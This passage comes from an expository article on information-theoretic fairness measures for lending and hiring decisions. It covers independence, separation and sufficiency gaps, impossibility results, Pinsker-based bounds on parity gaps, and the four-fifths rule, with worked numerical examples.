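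This is useful to a data owner who doesn't trust the company making the decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 categories. The bank Capital One used these categories to decide which credit card to show each visitor. If the network had made the categories independent of race, the bank could not have steered customers by race using the categories alone.

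The guarantee covers only decisions made "using the categories alone". It fails if the decision-maker knows anything else about a person that, together with Z, reveals something about their group, even if that extra information reveals nothing by itself. Suppose a country has two equally large regions, each with equal numbers of men and women. In the north, 80% of women and 20% of men work in services, and in the south the figures are reversed. Nationally, half of each sex works in services, so a person's sector reveals nothing about their sex, and neither does their region. Together, sector and region provide 0.278 bits of information about sex. A lender who approves service workers in the north and non-service workers in the south approves 80% of women and 20% of men.

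The condition also fails if a lender sets a different cut-off for each group, because the decision then uses A itself. It can fail if a loan officer interviews applicants, because the officer can usually see their sex and often guess their race. A change of population can also undo the guarantee. A representation may be independent of sex among all of a bank's customers but not among those who apply for a mortgage.

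A representation can also be independent of A but useless. Kairouz and colleagues point out that random noise is independent of everything, including whatever the lender wants to predict. Their method therefore limits how much the representation can differ from the original features. A strict limit keeps more useful information but may prevent full independence from A.

### Several attributes at once

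People belong to several groups at once, and a lender may have to consider sex, race and age together. One can treat all of them as a single attribute with a separate group for each combination. For two attributes, A₁ and A₂, the chain rule gives

I(Ŷ;A₁,A₂) = I(Ŷ;A₁) + I(Ŷ;A₂|A₁).

If the left side is zero, both terms on the right must be zero, so the decision is independent of A₁. Swapping the two attributes shows the same for A₂. Kang and colleagues state the general result that parity for a full set of attributes implies parity for every subset.

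The reverse is false. Suppose a company has equal numbers of applicants in four groups: women over 50, women 50 or under, men over 50, and men 50 or under. It hires all the women 50 or under and all the men over 50, and no one else.

| Share hired | 50 or under | Over 50 | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Women | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The company hires half of the men and half of the women, so sex alone carries 0 bits of information about its decisions. Age alone also carries 0 bits. Sex and age together determine every decision, so the pair carries 1 bit. An auditor who checked each attribute separately would approve a company that hires no older women.

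Kang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a milder case, in which acceptance rates are equal by sex and equal by race, but two of the four combined groups have lower rates than the other two. If those rates were 60% and 40% and the groups were equally large, sex and race together would carry 0.029 bits of information about the decision, while each alone would carry none.

Checking every combination is difficult because ten yes-or-no attributes already define 1,024 groups, many of which will contain very few people. The guarantee also covers only the listed attributes. Dwork and colleagues warn of subset targeting, in which a company treats a protected group equally as a whole but does business with the wrong part of it, possibly to prove a point. Mutual information cannot detect this if the relevant characteristic isn't among the attributes.

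### Is independence the right standard?

Zero mutual information shows that a decision-maker reaches each decision at the same rate in every group, but not that this parity is fair. Dwork and colleagues give examples where parity holds but the outcome is "blatantly unfair" to individuals, and conclude that parity is insufficient by itself. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call parity seriously flawed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

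Parity limits how many people a company accepts from each group, but not which people. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and half of each group is qualified. The company hires the 50 qualified applicants from group a, but picks 50 applicants from group b at random. About 25 of those 50 will be qualified. I(Ŷ;A) is zero, but hires from group b succeed only half as often as hires from group a. Critics call the resulting bad track record a self-fulfilling prophecy.

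This can happen without malice. Hardt and colleagues note that it arises naturally when a model has little training data about one group and so can't distinguish that group's good candidates from the others. A company that does want to discriminate can also use equal rates to hide it, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes this as particularly easy under statistical parity, another name for the same criterion.

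One reply is to require more than parity. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) looks for the most accurate predictions that satisfy parity. This rules out drawing names from the hat, because the company could have hired the 50 qualified applicants from group b without changing either group's rate. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) describes an adjustment that gives consistent predictions to students with the same rank within their own gender group. These methods work well against carelessness and malice, but they don't help much when the model ranks one group badly because it lacks data. An auditor can find that problem by comparing error rates between groups, which requires the recorded outcome Y as well as Ŷ and A.

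The other main objection is that independence can require inaccurate predictions. A perfect predictor has Ŷ = Y, so I(Ŷ;A) equals I(Y;A), which is zero only if the outcome is independent of group. Suppose 360 of 600 applicants in group a would repay a loan, and 80 of 400 in group b. Even a lender who knew who would repay would have to make at least 160 mistakes to satisfy independence. The lender could achieve this minimum by approving 60% of each group, including 160 people in group b who would not repay. Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, since it represents what actually happened, and their own criterion, separation, always permits one.

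This argument assumes that the recorded outcome is correct. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity for cases where flawed or biased measurement makes the record untrustworthy. Crime is the usual example. In *Responsible Data Science*, Stoyanovich quotes Mitchell, Potash and Barocas, who observe that crime rates reflect injustice in society, including in how a society defines crime. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups commit an offence, and the police catch a quarter of the offenders in group a and half of those in group b. The records then show rates of 5% and 10%. A model that predicts the records perfectly violates independence, although one that predicted the offences perfectly would satisfy it. But if the true rates differed, equal prediction rates would also be wrong, and we cannot tell from the police records alone whether they differ.

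Another reply is that equal access may be the aim, even if the records are accurate. A city allocating places at a popular school may want every group to have the same chance, whatever the children's predicted grades. *Machine learning fairness notions* describes parity as appealing when one decision is clearly preferable and nothing else is relevant, and as well suited to cases where a regulation imposes a standard. Dwork and colleagues developed a way to impose parity, which they call fair affirmative action, that equalises the groups' rates while treating similar people as similarly as possible.

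Dwork and colleagues prefer the criterion that similar people should have similar chances of each decision. They prove that this produces parity between two groups if and only if the groups are close in Earthmover distance, which measures how much one would have to change one group's members to make the group resemble the other. The criterion therefore conflicts with parity when the groups differ in ways that count as relevant to the decision. Someone still has to define which people are similar, and they acknowledge that this is one of the hardest parts of their approach.

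The accuracy objection is strongest for decisions like lending, where repayment is relatively easy to record and a default can hurt the borrower as well as the bank. It is much weaker for predictions of arrest. The objection about careless selection applies to both, so zero mutual information is never enough to show that a decision-maker treated individuals fairly.

### Why practice allows a tolerance

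People who adopt independence as a standard usually accept a small departure from it. One reason is arithmetic. If 7 people apply from one group and 10 from another, a lender can approve exactly the same share of both only by approving everyone or nobody. Another is chance, since even a lender who ignores group will rarely approve exactly equal shares.

The loss of accuracy also matters. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* treats limited dependence as an acceptable alternative to exact parity, and finds the most accurate predictions for any chosen level of disparity. A decision-maker can then see how much accuracy they would lose with each further step towards zero disparity.

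Some tolerances come from law, such as the 80 percent rule. The formal version that Hardt and colleagues discuss limits how far the protected group may fall behind but not how far it may get ahead, whereas a limit on mutual information applies in both directions.

If the mutual information between Z and the pair (sex, race) is within a given tolerance, the same tolerance holds for any decision based only on Z, and for sex and race separately. The equivalence with demographic parity holds only at exactly zero, so a lender who tolerates 0.01 bits still has to work out how large a gap in approval rates that allows.

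## Conditional versions and the conflict between fairness criteria

Even a perfect predictor can violate independence. People who consider such a predictor fair would rather compare applicants who are alike in some relevant way, such as those who would repay. Conditional mutual information measures the dependence that remains among them. It also helps explain why independence, separation and sufficiency conflict, because one equation links all three.

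### Separation and sufficiency in bits

The conditional mutual information in the proof of the data-processing inequality held the representation Z fixed. Holding the recorded outcome Y fixed instead gives

I(Ŷ;A|Y) = Σ P(y) · I(Ŷ;A|Y = y) = H(A|Y) − H(A|Y,Ŷ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes. None of the terms can be negative, so the average is zero only if every term is zero. Decisions are then independent of group among people who would repay and also among people who would not, which is separation. Swapping decision and outcome gives I(Y;A|Ŷ), which is zero exactly when sufficiency holds. Hertweck and Räz (2022), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, call I(Ŷ;A), I(Ŷ;A|Y) and I(Y;A|Ŷ) the independence gap, the separation gap and the sufficiency gap.

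The lender with 1,000 applicants, whose groups repay at rates of 60% and 20%, satisfies separation because it approves 70% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|
| I(Ŷ;A) | Independence gap | 0.029 |
| I(Ŷ;A\|Y) | Separation gap | 0 |
| I(Y;A\|Ŷ) | Sufficiency gap | 0.089 |
| I(Y;A) | Dependence of repayment on group | 0.118 |

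The sufficiency gap is an average over approved and refused applicants. Among the approved, 84% of group a and 47% of group b repay, which gives 0.099 bits. Among the refused, 36% and 9% would have repaid, which gives 0.082 bits.

Conditioning removed all the dependence between this lender's decisions and group, but it can also create dependence. In the earlier example of services work in the north and south, sector reveals a person's sex only to someone who also knows their region.

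An auditor can also condition on variables other than the outcome. *Classification* describes comparing people with the same education, which permits the decision-maker to treat education levels differently. An employer who wanted to exclude a group could then demand a degree that the job doesn't need and that few members of the group have, and the measured dependence among people with the same education would be zero. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) compares the choice of conditioning variables to the legal question of whether a practice that disadvantages a group has an objective justification, which auditors can't answer with statistics.

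### Direct, indirect and latent prejudice

Conditioning on all the features gives I(Ŷ;A|X), the dependence between decision and group among people with identical features. It is zero for any model that uses only X, so this is the quantity that deleting the sensitive attribute controls. In their 2012 paper, Kamishima and colleagues distinguish three kinds of prejudice, each of which is a form of statistical dependence:

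| Kind of prejudice | Dependence between | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Decision and group, among people with the same features | I(Ŷ;A\|X) |
| Indirect | Decision and group | I(Ŷ;A) |
| Latent | Features and group | I(X;A) |

They illustrate indirect prejudice with the case of a shared feature plus separate noise, in which their Y is the value a model predicts:

Y = X + noise, A = X + noise.

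X could be a person's years of work experience, A their age and Y the credit limit that a bank's model assigns them. Age and credit limit both depend on experience, each with its own independent noise. Among people with the same experience, only this noise varies, so credit limit is independent of age and there is no direct prejudice. Across all customers, however, people with high limits tend to be older because both quantities rise with experience.

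In an example of latent prejudice, the decision Ŷ equals one feature plus noise, and the sensitive attribute A equals a second, unrelated feature plus noise. The decision is then independent of A, but the features contain information about A (0.5 bits if the features and noise terms are normally distributed with equal variances). Kamishima and colleagues worry that a learning algorithm could exploit this information, though they add that laws rarely require its removal. Their version of the example mistakenly defines X as the sum of the two features. Among people with the same sum, a high first feature implies a low second one, so the decision and A are dependent given X, with I(Ŷ;A|X) equal to 0.085 bits. The example works if X is the pair of features.

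If a model uses only X, the data-processing inequality gives I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(X;A), so removing latent prejudice also removes indirect prejudice. The reverse is not true, as the two-feature example shows. Auditors can also estimate I(Y;A|X), which measures how much the recorded outcomes differ by group among people with the same features.

### One equation for three criteria

The equation that links the criteria comes from asking how much the decision and the outcome together reveal about a person's group. By the chain rule, we can learn the decision first or the outcome first:

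I(A;Ŷ,Y) = I(A;Ŷ) + I(A;Y|Ŷ)

I(A;Ŷ,Y) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Ŷ|Y).

Both orders give the same total, so

I(A;Ŷ) + I(A;Y|Ŷ) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Ŷ|Y).

The independence gap plus the sufficiency gap therefore equals I(A;Y), the dependence of outcomes on group, plus the separation gap. For the lender above, 0.029 + 0.089 = 0.118 + 0. The lender's policy affects every term except I(A;Y), which Hertweck and Räz call the legacy term because it depends only on the state of the world when the data are recorded.

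If the groups have the same outcome rates, the legacy term is zero and the separation gap is the sum of the independence and sufficiency gaps. Separation then guarantees both independence and sufficiency. The criteria conflict only when outcome rates differ, and how they conflict depends on which two are compared.

Independence and sufficiency can't both hold in that case, because together they would make the left side zero, while the right side is at least I(A;Y), which is positive. This proof needs no further assumption about the number of outcomes or the quality of the predictions. The two gaps must add up to at least I(A;Y), or 0.118 bits for these applicants, though a lender can choose how to divide this amount between them.

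For independence and separation, the equation alone gives no contradiction. If both gaps are zero, the sufficiency gap simply equals I(A;Y). The impossibility proof in *Classification* needs two more assumptions: the outcome has only two values, and the predictions are related to it. Under separation, every group has the same approval rate t among people who would repay and the same rate f among the others. If a share p of a group would repay, the group's overall approval rate is f + (t − f)p, and the parity gap between two groups is

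(t − f)(pₐ − p_b).

For the lender above, this is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if t = f, meaning people who would repay and people who would not are equally likely to get a loan. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) derive a similar relation for whole distributions of scores in *The Pokémon Theorem*, and conclude that a score satisfying both criteria carries no information about a yes-or-no outcome when the groups' outcome rates differ.

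With three outcomes, a useful decision can satisfy both independence and separation. Suppose that in each of two groups, a lender approves 90% of people who would repay on time, 50% of those who would repay late and 10% of those who would default.

| | On time | Late | Default | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Group b | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |

Separation holds because the lender uses the same three rates in both groups, and independence holds because the overall rates are equal. Grazioso and colleagues prove that both can hold exactly when applying the model's decision rates to the difference between each group's outcome rates and the overall outcome rates gives zero. They expect this to be "exceedingly rare" in practice, since nothing in ordinary training would cause it.

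Separation and sufficiency can both hold if prediction is perfect, so the argument also assumes that the lender makes mistakes. In group a, 360 people would repay and 240 would not, so the odds of repayment are 1.5. In group b, 80 would repay and 320 would not, so the odds are 0.25. Learning that the lender approved someone multiplies these odds by t/f, which is the same for both groups under separation. Here t/f is 3.5, so the odds become 5.25 in group a and 0.875 in group b. Different odds multiplied by the same factor stay different unless the factor is zero or infinite.

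*Classification* proves the conflict for any yes-or-no decision with a nonzero false positive rate. The statement needs one exception, which *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) points out: a classifier that is always wrong, with Ŷ = 1 − Y, satisfies both criteria. Grazioso and colleagues cover any number of outcomes, under the assumption that some decision has positive probability in the group whose outcome rates differ and for people with every outcome. If ŷ is such a decision, the two criteria together imply

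P(y|a) / P(y) = P(ŷ|a) / P(ŷ), for every outcome y.

The right side doesn't depend on y, so the group's outcome rates are a constant multiple of the overall rates. Both sets of rates add up to 1, so the constant must be 1 and the group's outcome rates must equal the overall rates.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) calls equal outcome rates and perfect prediction "two very different utopias" and notes that ProPublica's COMPAS data met neither condition. However, the proof applies both criteria to the same decision, so, as *Classification* notes, it does not rule out a score that satisfies sufficiency and a decision, based on that score, that satisfies separation. A lender could achieve this by setting different cut-offs for different groups, with some randomisation, but it would then be using the sensitive attribute openly.

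All these proofs concern exact equality, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved an approximate version for calibration and equal error rates. According to *Beyond Impossibility*, the core of their argument is that when outcome rates differ substantially, the sum of two products must be close to 1. The first product is the approval rate among repayers times the repayment rate among the approved, and the second is the refusal rate among repayers times the repayment rate among the refused. The sum is 1 for a perfect classifier and also for one that is always wrong. *Beyond Impossibility* therefore looks for a result about accuracy, which a decision-maker could interpret more easily.

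### Where the criteria overlap

The chain-rule equation shows how the gaps add up but not why a particular gap exists. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, divide the information that decision and outcome provide about group into four parts. Some is unique to the decision and some is unique to the outcome. Redundant information is available from either one. Synergistic information appears only when we know both, just as the individual digits of a postcode may reveal nothing about race while the whole code reveals a lot. The gaps are sums of these parts:

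- Independence gap = unique to decision + redundant
- Separation gap = unique to decision + synergistic
- Sufficiency gap = unique to outcome + synergistic
- I(A;Y) = unique to outcome + redundant

Hamman and Dutta give four hiring examples, each with only one part. Every example has two groups of equal size. In the first and third, qualification is unrelated to group, and in the third, half of each group is qualified. In the second and fourth, 90% of one group and 10% of the other are qualified.

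| Who gets hired | Only part present | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one group, nobody in the other | Unique to decision | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Exactly the qualified applicants | Redundant | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 |
| The qualified from one group, the unqualified from the other | Synergistic | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| People chosen by lottery | Unique to outcome | 0 | 0 | 0.53 bits |

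In the fourth example, hiring must work something like a lottery. Hamman and Dutta specify only that hiring is independent of group, but with a yes-or-no outcome, satisfying separation as well requires hiring to be unrelated to qualification.

The paper's first theorem derives an impossibility result from the decomposition. If decision and outcome together provide any information about group, at least one of the four parts must be positive, so at least one gap must also be positive. The printed theorem has "nonnegative" instead of "positive", which must be a mistake because all four parts are always nonnegative.

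Several of their other theorems follow from the chain-rule equation alone. For example, if independence holds, the sufficiency gap equals I(A;Y) plus the separation gap, so it is at least as large as the separation gap. The decomposition also explains which criteria can improve together. The independence and separation gaps both contain the information unique to the decision, and the separation and sufficiency gaps both contain the synergistic part, but the independence and sufficiency gaps have no component in common.

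Assigning numbers to the parts requires an additional definition, because ordinary mutual information gives only three independent equations for four unknowns. Hamman and Dutta use a 2014 definition by Bertschinger and colleagues, in which the information unique to the decision is the smallest value of I(Ŷ;A|Y) across all joint distributions that match the actual table of decisions by group and the actual table of outcomes by group. The choice of definition affects their measurements but not their theorems.

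Their experiment on the Adult data illustrates the conflict. They trained a neural network to predict income under penalties for violating one, two or all three criteria. The mutual information between recorded income and sex was 0.037 bits throughout. Penalizing only violations of independence left 0.012 bits of redundant information and 0.024 bits unique to the outcome. With all three penalties, the first three parts fell to 0.000 and all 0.037 bits were unique to the outcome, the same pattern as in the lottery. Since income is a yes-or-no outcome in these data, the network's predictions were probably almost useless.

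### Improving two criteria by degrees

Even when two criteria can't both hold exactly, a lender may be able to reduce both gaps. Hertweck and Räz tested this by training logistic regression models on the Adult data set, COMPAS records from ProPublica, and 1,000 German credit records. They added one gap at a time to the training objective as a penalty, varied its weight from 0 to 100, and measured how the other gaps changed.

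Penalising the independence gap also reduced the separation gap, and vice versa. The only similar result for separation and sufficiency was on the German credit data, where penalising the sufficiency gap seemed to improve separation. Hertweck and Räz suggest that ordinary training already brings sufficiency close to its best value, since a model that predicts accurately from informative features tends to satisfy it approximately.

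The joint improvement in independence and separation is real, but it is less encouraging than it sounds because any method that pushes a model far enough towards giving everyone the same decision will eventually shrink both gaps. A lender that approves everyone, for example, has an independence gap and a separation gap of zero. Its sufficiency gap equals I(A;Y), so sufficiency doesn't benefit in the same way. Both penalties did reduce accuracy in these experiments. Hertweck and Räz also leave open what an intermediate gap means morally.

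### The cost of parity in accuracy

When outcome rates differ, any lender that satisfies independence must make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome:

error rate in group a + error rate in group b ≥ |pₐ − p_b|,

where pₐ and p_b are the groups' outcome rates. The proof takes two steps. Within a group, the error rate is at least the difference between the share of people the lender approves and the share who would repay, because each mistake can change the approved share by only one person. If the lender approves the same share q of both groups, the two differences are |pₐ − q| and |p_b − q|, and these add up to at least |pₐ − p_b|.

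With repayment rates of 60% and 20%, the two error rates must add up to at least 40%, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. A lender who knew exactly who would repay could reach this limit by approving the same share of each group, anywhere from 20% to 60%. The total number of mistakes would range from 160 at 60%, all in the smaller group b, to 240 at 20%, all in group a. Both policies reach the limit because it is a sum of the groups' error rates, which are not weighted by group size.

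If the lender allows a parity gap, the limit falls by the size of that gap. Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult data, where the outcome rates of 31.0% and 11.3% differ by 0.197. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second, the adversary, to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal representation. They also trained the first network to make sex harder for the adversary to predict. The last column subtracts the parity gap from 0.197.

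| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Parity gap | Lower limit on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The results are consistent with the limit, but they also show that it is of little use for predicting how an imperfect model behaves. Between the first and third rows, the limit rose by 0.157 while the actual sum rose by 0.020. The network already made many mistakes, and it could remove most of the parity gap by changing which mistakes it made. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 was a much worse trade-off, adding 3.5 percentage points of error while barely changing the parity gap.

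### The cost of separation in accuracy

Separation permits a perfect predictor, so its cost is harder to establish. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, measures a decision's usefulness by I(Ŷ;Y), its mutual information with the outcome, and its violation of separation by I(Ŷ;A|Y). The chain rule gives what Xu calls a budget identity:

I(Ŷ;Y) + I(Ŷ;A|Y) = I(Ŷ;(Y,A)).

The right side is the total information the decision gives about outcome and group together, and it can't exceed what the available data contain. The identity doesn't by itself force a trade-off, because the right side changes with the decision. For example, a perfect predictor of a yes-or-no outcome has the greatest possible usefulness and no violation.

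Xu next considers the frontier, the greatest usefulness attainable at each permitted level of violation. If the lender tosses a coin to choose between two predictors and records which one it used, the usefulness and violation are averages of the two predictors' values. For example, an equal mix of a predictor with 0.15 bits of usefulness and no violation and one with 0.25 bits of usefulness and 0.04 bits of violation gives 0.20 bits of usefulness and 0.02 bits of violation. Any point on the straight line between two attainable points is therefore attainable too, which makes the frontier concave. Each further reduction in violation thus lowers usefulness by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size. The lender has to record the coin toss because hiding it generally makes the decisions less informative than the average.

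A strict trade-off between usefulness and separation also requires that the features be independent of group among people with the same outcome, and that every outcome occur in every group. Xu proves that, under these conditions, no decision that satisfies separation is more useful than the best decision based on the features alone. A more useful decision must use the sensitive attribute and violate separation.

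Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants has only one feature, a test that 70% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers pass in both groups. Approving everyone who passes satisfies separation, with 0.189 bits of usefulness and 244 mistakes. But only 47% of those who pass in group b would repay, so a lender who looked at group and wanted to minimise mistakes would refuse all of group b. That reduces the mistakes to 236 and raises the usefulness to 0.212 bits. It also raises the violation of separation from zero to 0.179 bits, because the lender now approves 70% of the repayers in group a and none in group b.

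The second condition excludes cases such as an outcome that is identical to group membership, where perfect prediction satisfies separation even if the features are useless. The first condition is much more restrictive. For example, the "relationship" column in the Adult data reveals many people's sex whatever their income. Xu acknowledges that raw data may not meet this condition and suggests transforming the features so that they do. Without such a transformation, a model that isn't given the sensitive attribute can still violate separation, and the theorem doesn't determine how much usefulness the model would have to lose to satisfy it.

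## What a small positive value guarantees

The parity gap that a limit on mutual information permits depends on the sizes of the groups. If a lender allows 0.01 bits of mutual information between decisions and group, the approval rates of two equally large groups can differ by at most 12 percentage points. But if one group makes up only 1% of applicants, the lender can approve 20% of that group and 75% of everyone else without exceeding 0.01 bits.

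### Pinsker's inequality and the parity gap

Both figures follow from how KL divergence relates to total variation distance. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV(P,Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the difference between two approval rates. Pinsker's inequality, with the divergence in nats, is

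D(P‖Q) ≥ 2 · TV(P,Q)².

Let p be group a's share of applicants and g the parity gap. The pooled approval rate lies between the two groups' rates, closer to that of the larger group. Group a's rate differs from it by (1 − p)g and group b's by pg. Since mutual information is the average of the groups' divergences from the pool, weighted by size, Pinsker's inequality gives

I(Ŷ;A) ≥ p · 2(1 − p)²g² + (1 − p) · 2p²g² = 2p(1 − p)g².

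Solving for the gap gives

g ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) ), with I in nats.

A weaker bound follows from a lemma of Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*. They first average the distances between each group's decisions and the pool, which gives 2p(1 − p)g, and then square the average. The result is

g ≤ √(I/2) / (2p(1 − p)).

The square of an average is less than the average of the squares, and the difference is large when the distances are very unequal, which happens when one group is small. The table applies both bounds to a lender who approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, so the true gap is always 0.20.

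| Smaller group's share | I(Ŷ;A), bits | Weaker bound on the gap | Sharper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0290 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.0105 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.0012 | 1.01 | 0.20 |

The weaker bound guarantees nothing in the last row, because no gap can exceed 1. The sharper bound is almost exact in every row, so someone who knows the group sizes can recover the gap from the mutual information. Pinsker's inequality is this accurate only when approval rates are near 50%.

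### Small groups

The lender treats each group the same way in every row of the table, but the mutual information falls by a factor of 25. In the last row, the small group's decisions diverge from the pool by a large amount, 0.115 bits, but the group has a weight of only 1%. A fixed limit on mutual information therefore protects small groups less. If a lender refused everyone in a group that makes up 8 in 10,000 applicants and approved everyone else, the mutual information would be 0.0094 bits.

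Dividing by H(A), the entropy of the sensitive attribute, reduces this problem because H(A) also falls when one group is small. For the 60/40 lender, the normalised value is 2.9% with equal groups, 2.2% when the smaller group's share is 10%, and 1.4% when it is 1%. The next table shows the largest gap that the sharper bound allows under two limits.

| Smaller group's share | Limit of 0.01 bits | Limit of 1% of H(A) |
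|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | No guarantee | 0.20 |

The normalised limit still weakens as the group shrinks, but slowly. Calculating mutual information as if all groups were equally large, using each group's actual approval rates, removes the problem completely. The 60/40 lender's mutual information is then 0.029 bits whatever the group sizes, and a limit of 0.01 bits always keeps the gap between two groups' approval rates below 0.12. The reweighted figure no longer measures how much a decision reveals about a random applicant's group, but a fairness auditor usually cares more about how the lender treats each group.

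### Rare decisions and the four-fifths rule

Mutual information also gives little weight to differences in rare decisions. If a company selects 2% of one group and 1% of another, equally large group, members of the second group have half the chance of being selected, but the mutual information is only 0.0012 bits. This is less than a twentieth of the value for rates of 60% and 40%.

Under the four-fifths rule (or 80 percent rule) used in the US, the ratio of the rates should be at least 0.80. No threshold on mutual information reproduces this rule, as these cases with groups of equal size show.

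| Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Parity gap | I(Ŷ;A), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 72% | 0.80 | Met | 0.18 | 0.039 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.67 | Not met | 0.20 | 0.029 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | Met | 0.10 | 0.0073 |
| 2% and 1% | 0.50 | Not met | 0.01 | 0.0012 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | Met | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The company with the highest mutual information meets the four-fifths rule. This can happen because mutual information treats selection and rejection alike, whereas the rule compares only selection rates. The company selects 90% of one group and 72% of the other, so it rejects 10% and 28%. For a loan that most people get, being refused almost three times as often is a serious disadvantage that the rule misses. For a job that few people get, the ratio of selection rates is closer to what applicants care about.

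The rule's legal position is changing, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic of ratios and gaps. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind, according to *The Big Ten*, a review of the agency's agenda by the law firm Constangy. National Law Review reports projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for it to take effect. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines, according to the EEOC's summary of the plan.

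### Decisions made later from a representation

A data owner who releases a representation Z usually doesn't know what decisions others will make from it. The data-processing inequality implies that I(Ŷ;A) is at most I(Z;A) for any decision Ŷ based on Z alone, so the bound on the parity gap still holds with I(Z;A) in place of I(Ŷ;A). If the groups are equally large and I(Z;A) is 0.01 bits, no yes-or-no decision based on Z alone can have a parity gap above 0.12.

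Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, prove a guarantee of this kind by another route. They first show that the gap g cannot exceed the distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. They then use a refinement of Pinsker's inequality to obtain

I(Z;A) ≥ (1 − p) · f(pg) + p · f((1 − p)g),

where f(v) is at least v²/2 + v⁴/36 + v⁶/288. The right side rises with g, so a limit on I(Z;A) is also a limit on the gap. When they trained representations of the Adult data with penalties of different strengths, the estimated I(Z;A) was always above the minimum that the formula gives for the observed gap.

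Their distance is the sum of all absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. The gap cannot exceed half of that sum, so their limit on the gap is about twice as large as it needs to be. For groups of equal size and 0.01 bits of mutual information, their limit is 0.24 instead of 0.12. With g replaced by 2g in the formula, the extra terms lower the limit slightly when gaps are large. For a group with a share of 1%, they lower it from 0.59 to 0.57 at 0.01 bits.

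Gupta and colleagues also cover more than two groups, but their guarantee weakens quickly as groups get smaller. With ten equal groups and 0.01 bits, it allows any gap at all. The argument from Pinsker's inequality does better. For two groups with shares pᵢ and pⱼ, the other groups' terms in the average cannot be negative, so

g ≤ √( (I/2) · (1/pᵢ + 1/pⱼ) ), with I in nats.

With ten equal groups and 0.01 bits, none of the 45 gaps between pairs of groups can exceed 0.26.

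According to Gupta and colleagues, limiting I(Z;A) also rules out bad-faith ways of reaching parity, such as choosing qualified people from one group and random people from the other. A company that sees only Z can't do this deliberately, because it can't tell the groups apart, but it can still do it by accident. For example, a test's scores might have the same distribution in both groups but predict job performance in only one. A company that hires the top half of scorers would satisfy parity without knowing anyone's group, but it would be choosing at random from the group whose performance the test doesn't predict.

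### Any bounded test

Some auditors may want to check more than approval rates. They might compare average scores, the spread of scores, or the share of each group above some cut-off. Xu proves a bound that covers all such tests together. Let h be any numerical function of the decision, score or representation and k any numerical function of the sensitive attribute, both with values between −1 and 1. Their covariance, the average of their product minus the product of their averages, then satisfies

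|Cov(h, k)| ≤ √(2I), with I in nats.

The covariance is the difference between the average of hk under the actual joint distribution and its average under independence. Since hk is between −1 and 1, this difference is at most twice the total variation distance between the two distributions, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of the mutual information.

For the 60/40 lender with equal groups, coding approval as 1 and refusal as −1, and the two groups likewise, gives a covariance of 0.200. The bound is 0.201, so no general bound could be much tighter. But covariance is weighted by group size. If the smaller group's share is 1%, the covariance is only 0.008, although the parity gap is still 0.20. Converting the covariance bound into a bound on the gap gives the weaker formula, √(I/2) / (2p(1 − p)). An auditor concerned about a small group should therefore use the sharper bound directly.

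Xu extends the result to separation. The covariance among people with the same recorded outcome, averaged over outcomes, is at most √(2I(Ŷ;A|Y)). The dependence can be much stronger than average among people with a rare outcome. If 5% of borrowers default, the covariance among defaulters could be about 4.5 times this bound.

### Other measures of dependence

Several other quantities are zero only under independence, and researchers have used them as fairness penalties. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, use what they call exponential Rényi mutual information, which is the same as the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution and the product of its margins:

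χ² = Σ P(ŷ, a)² / (P(ŷ) P(a)) − 1.

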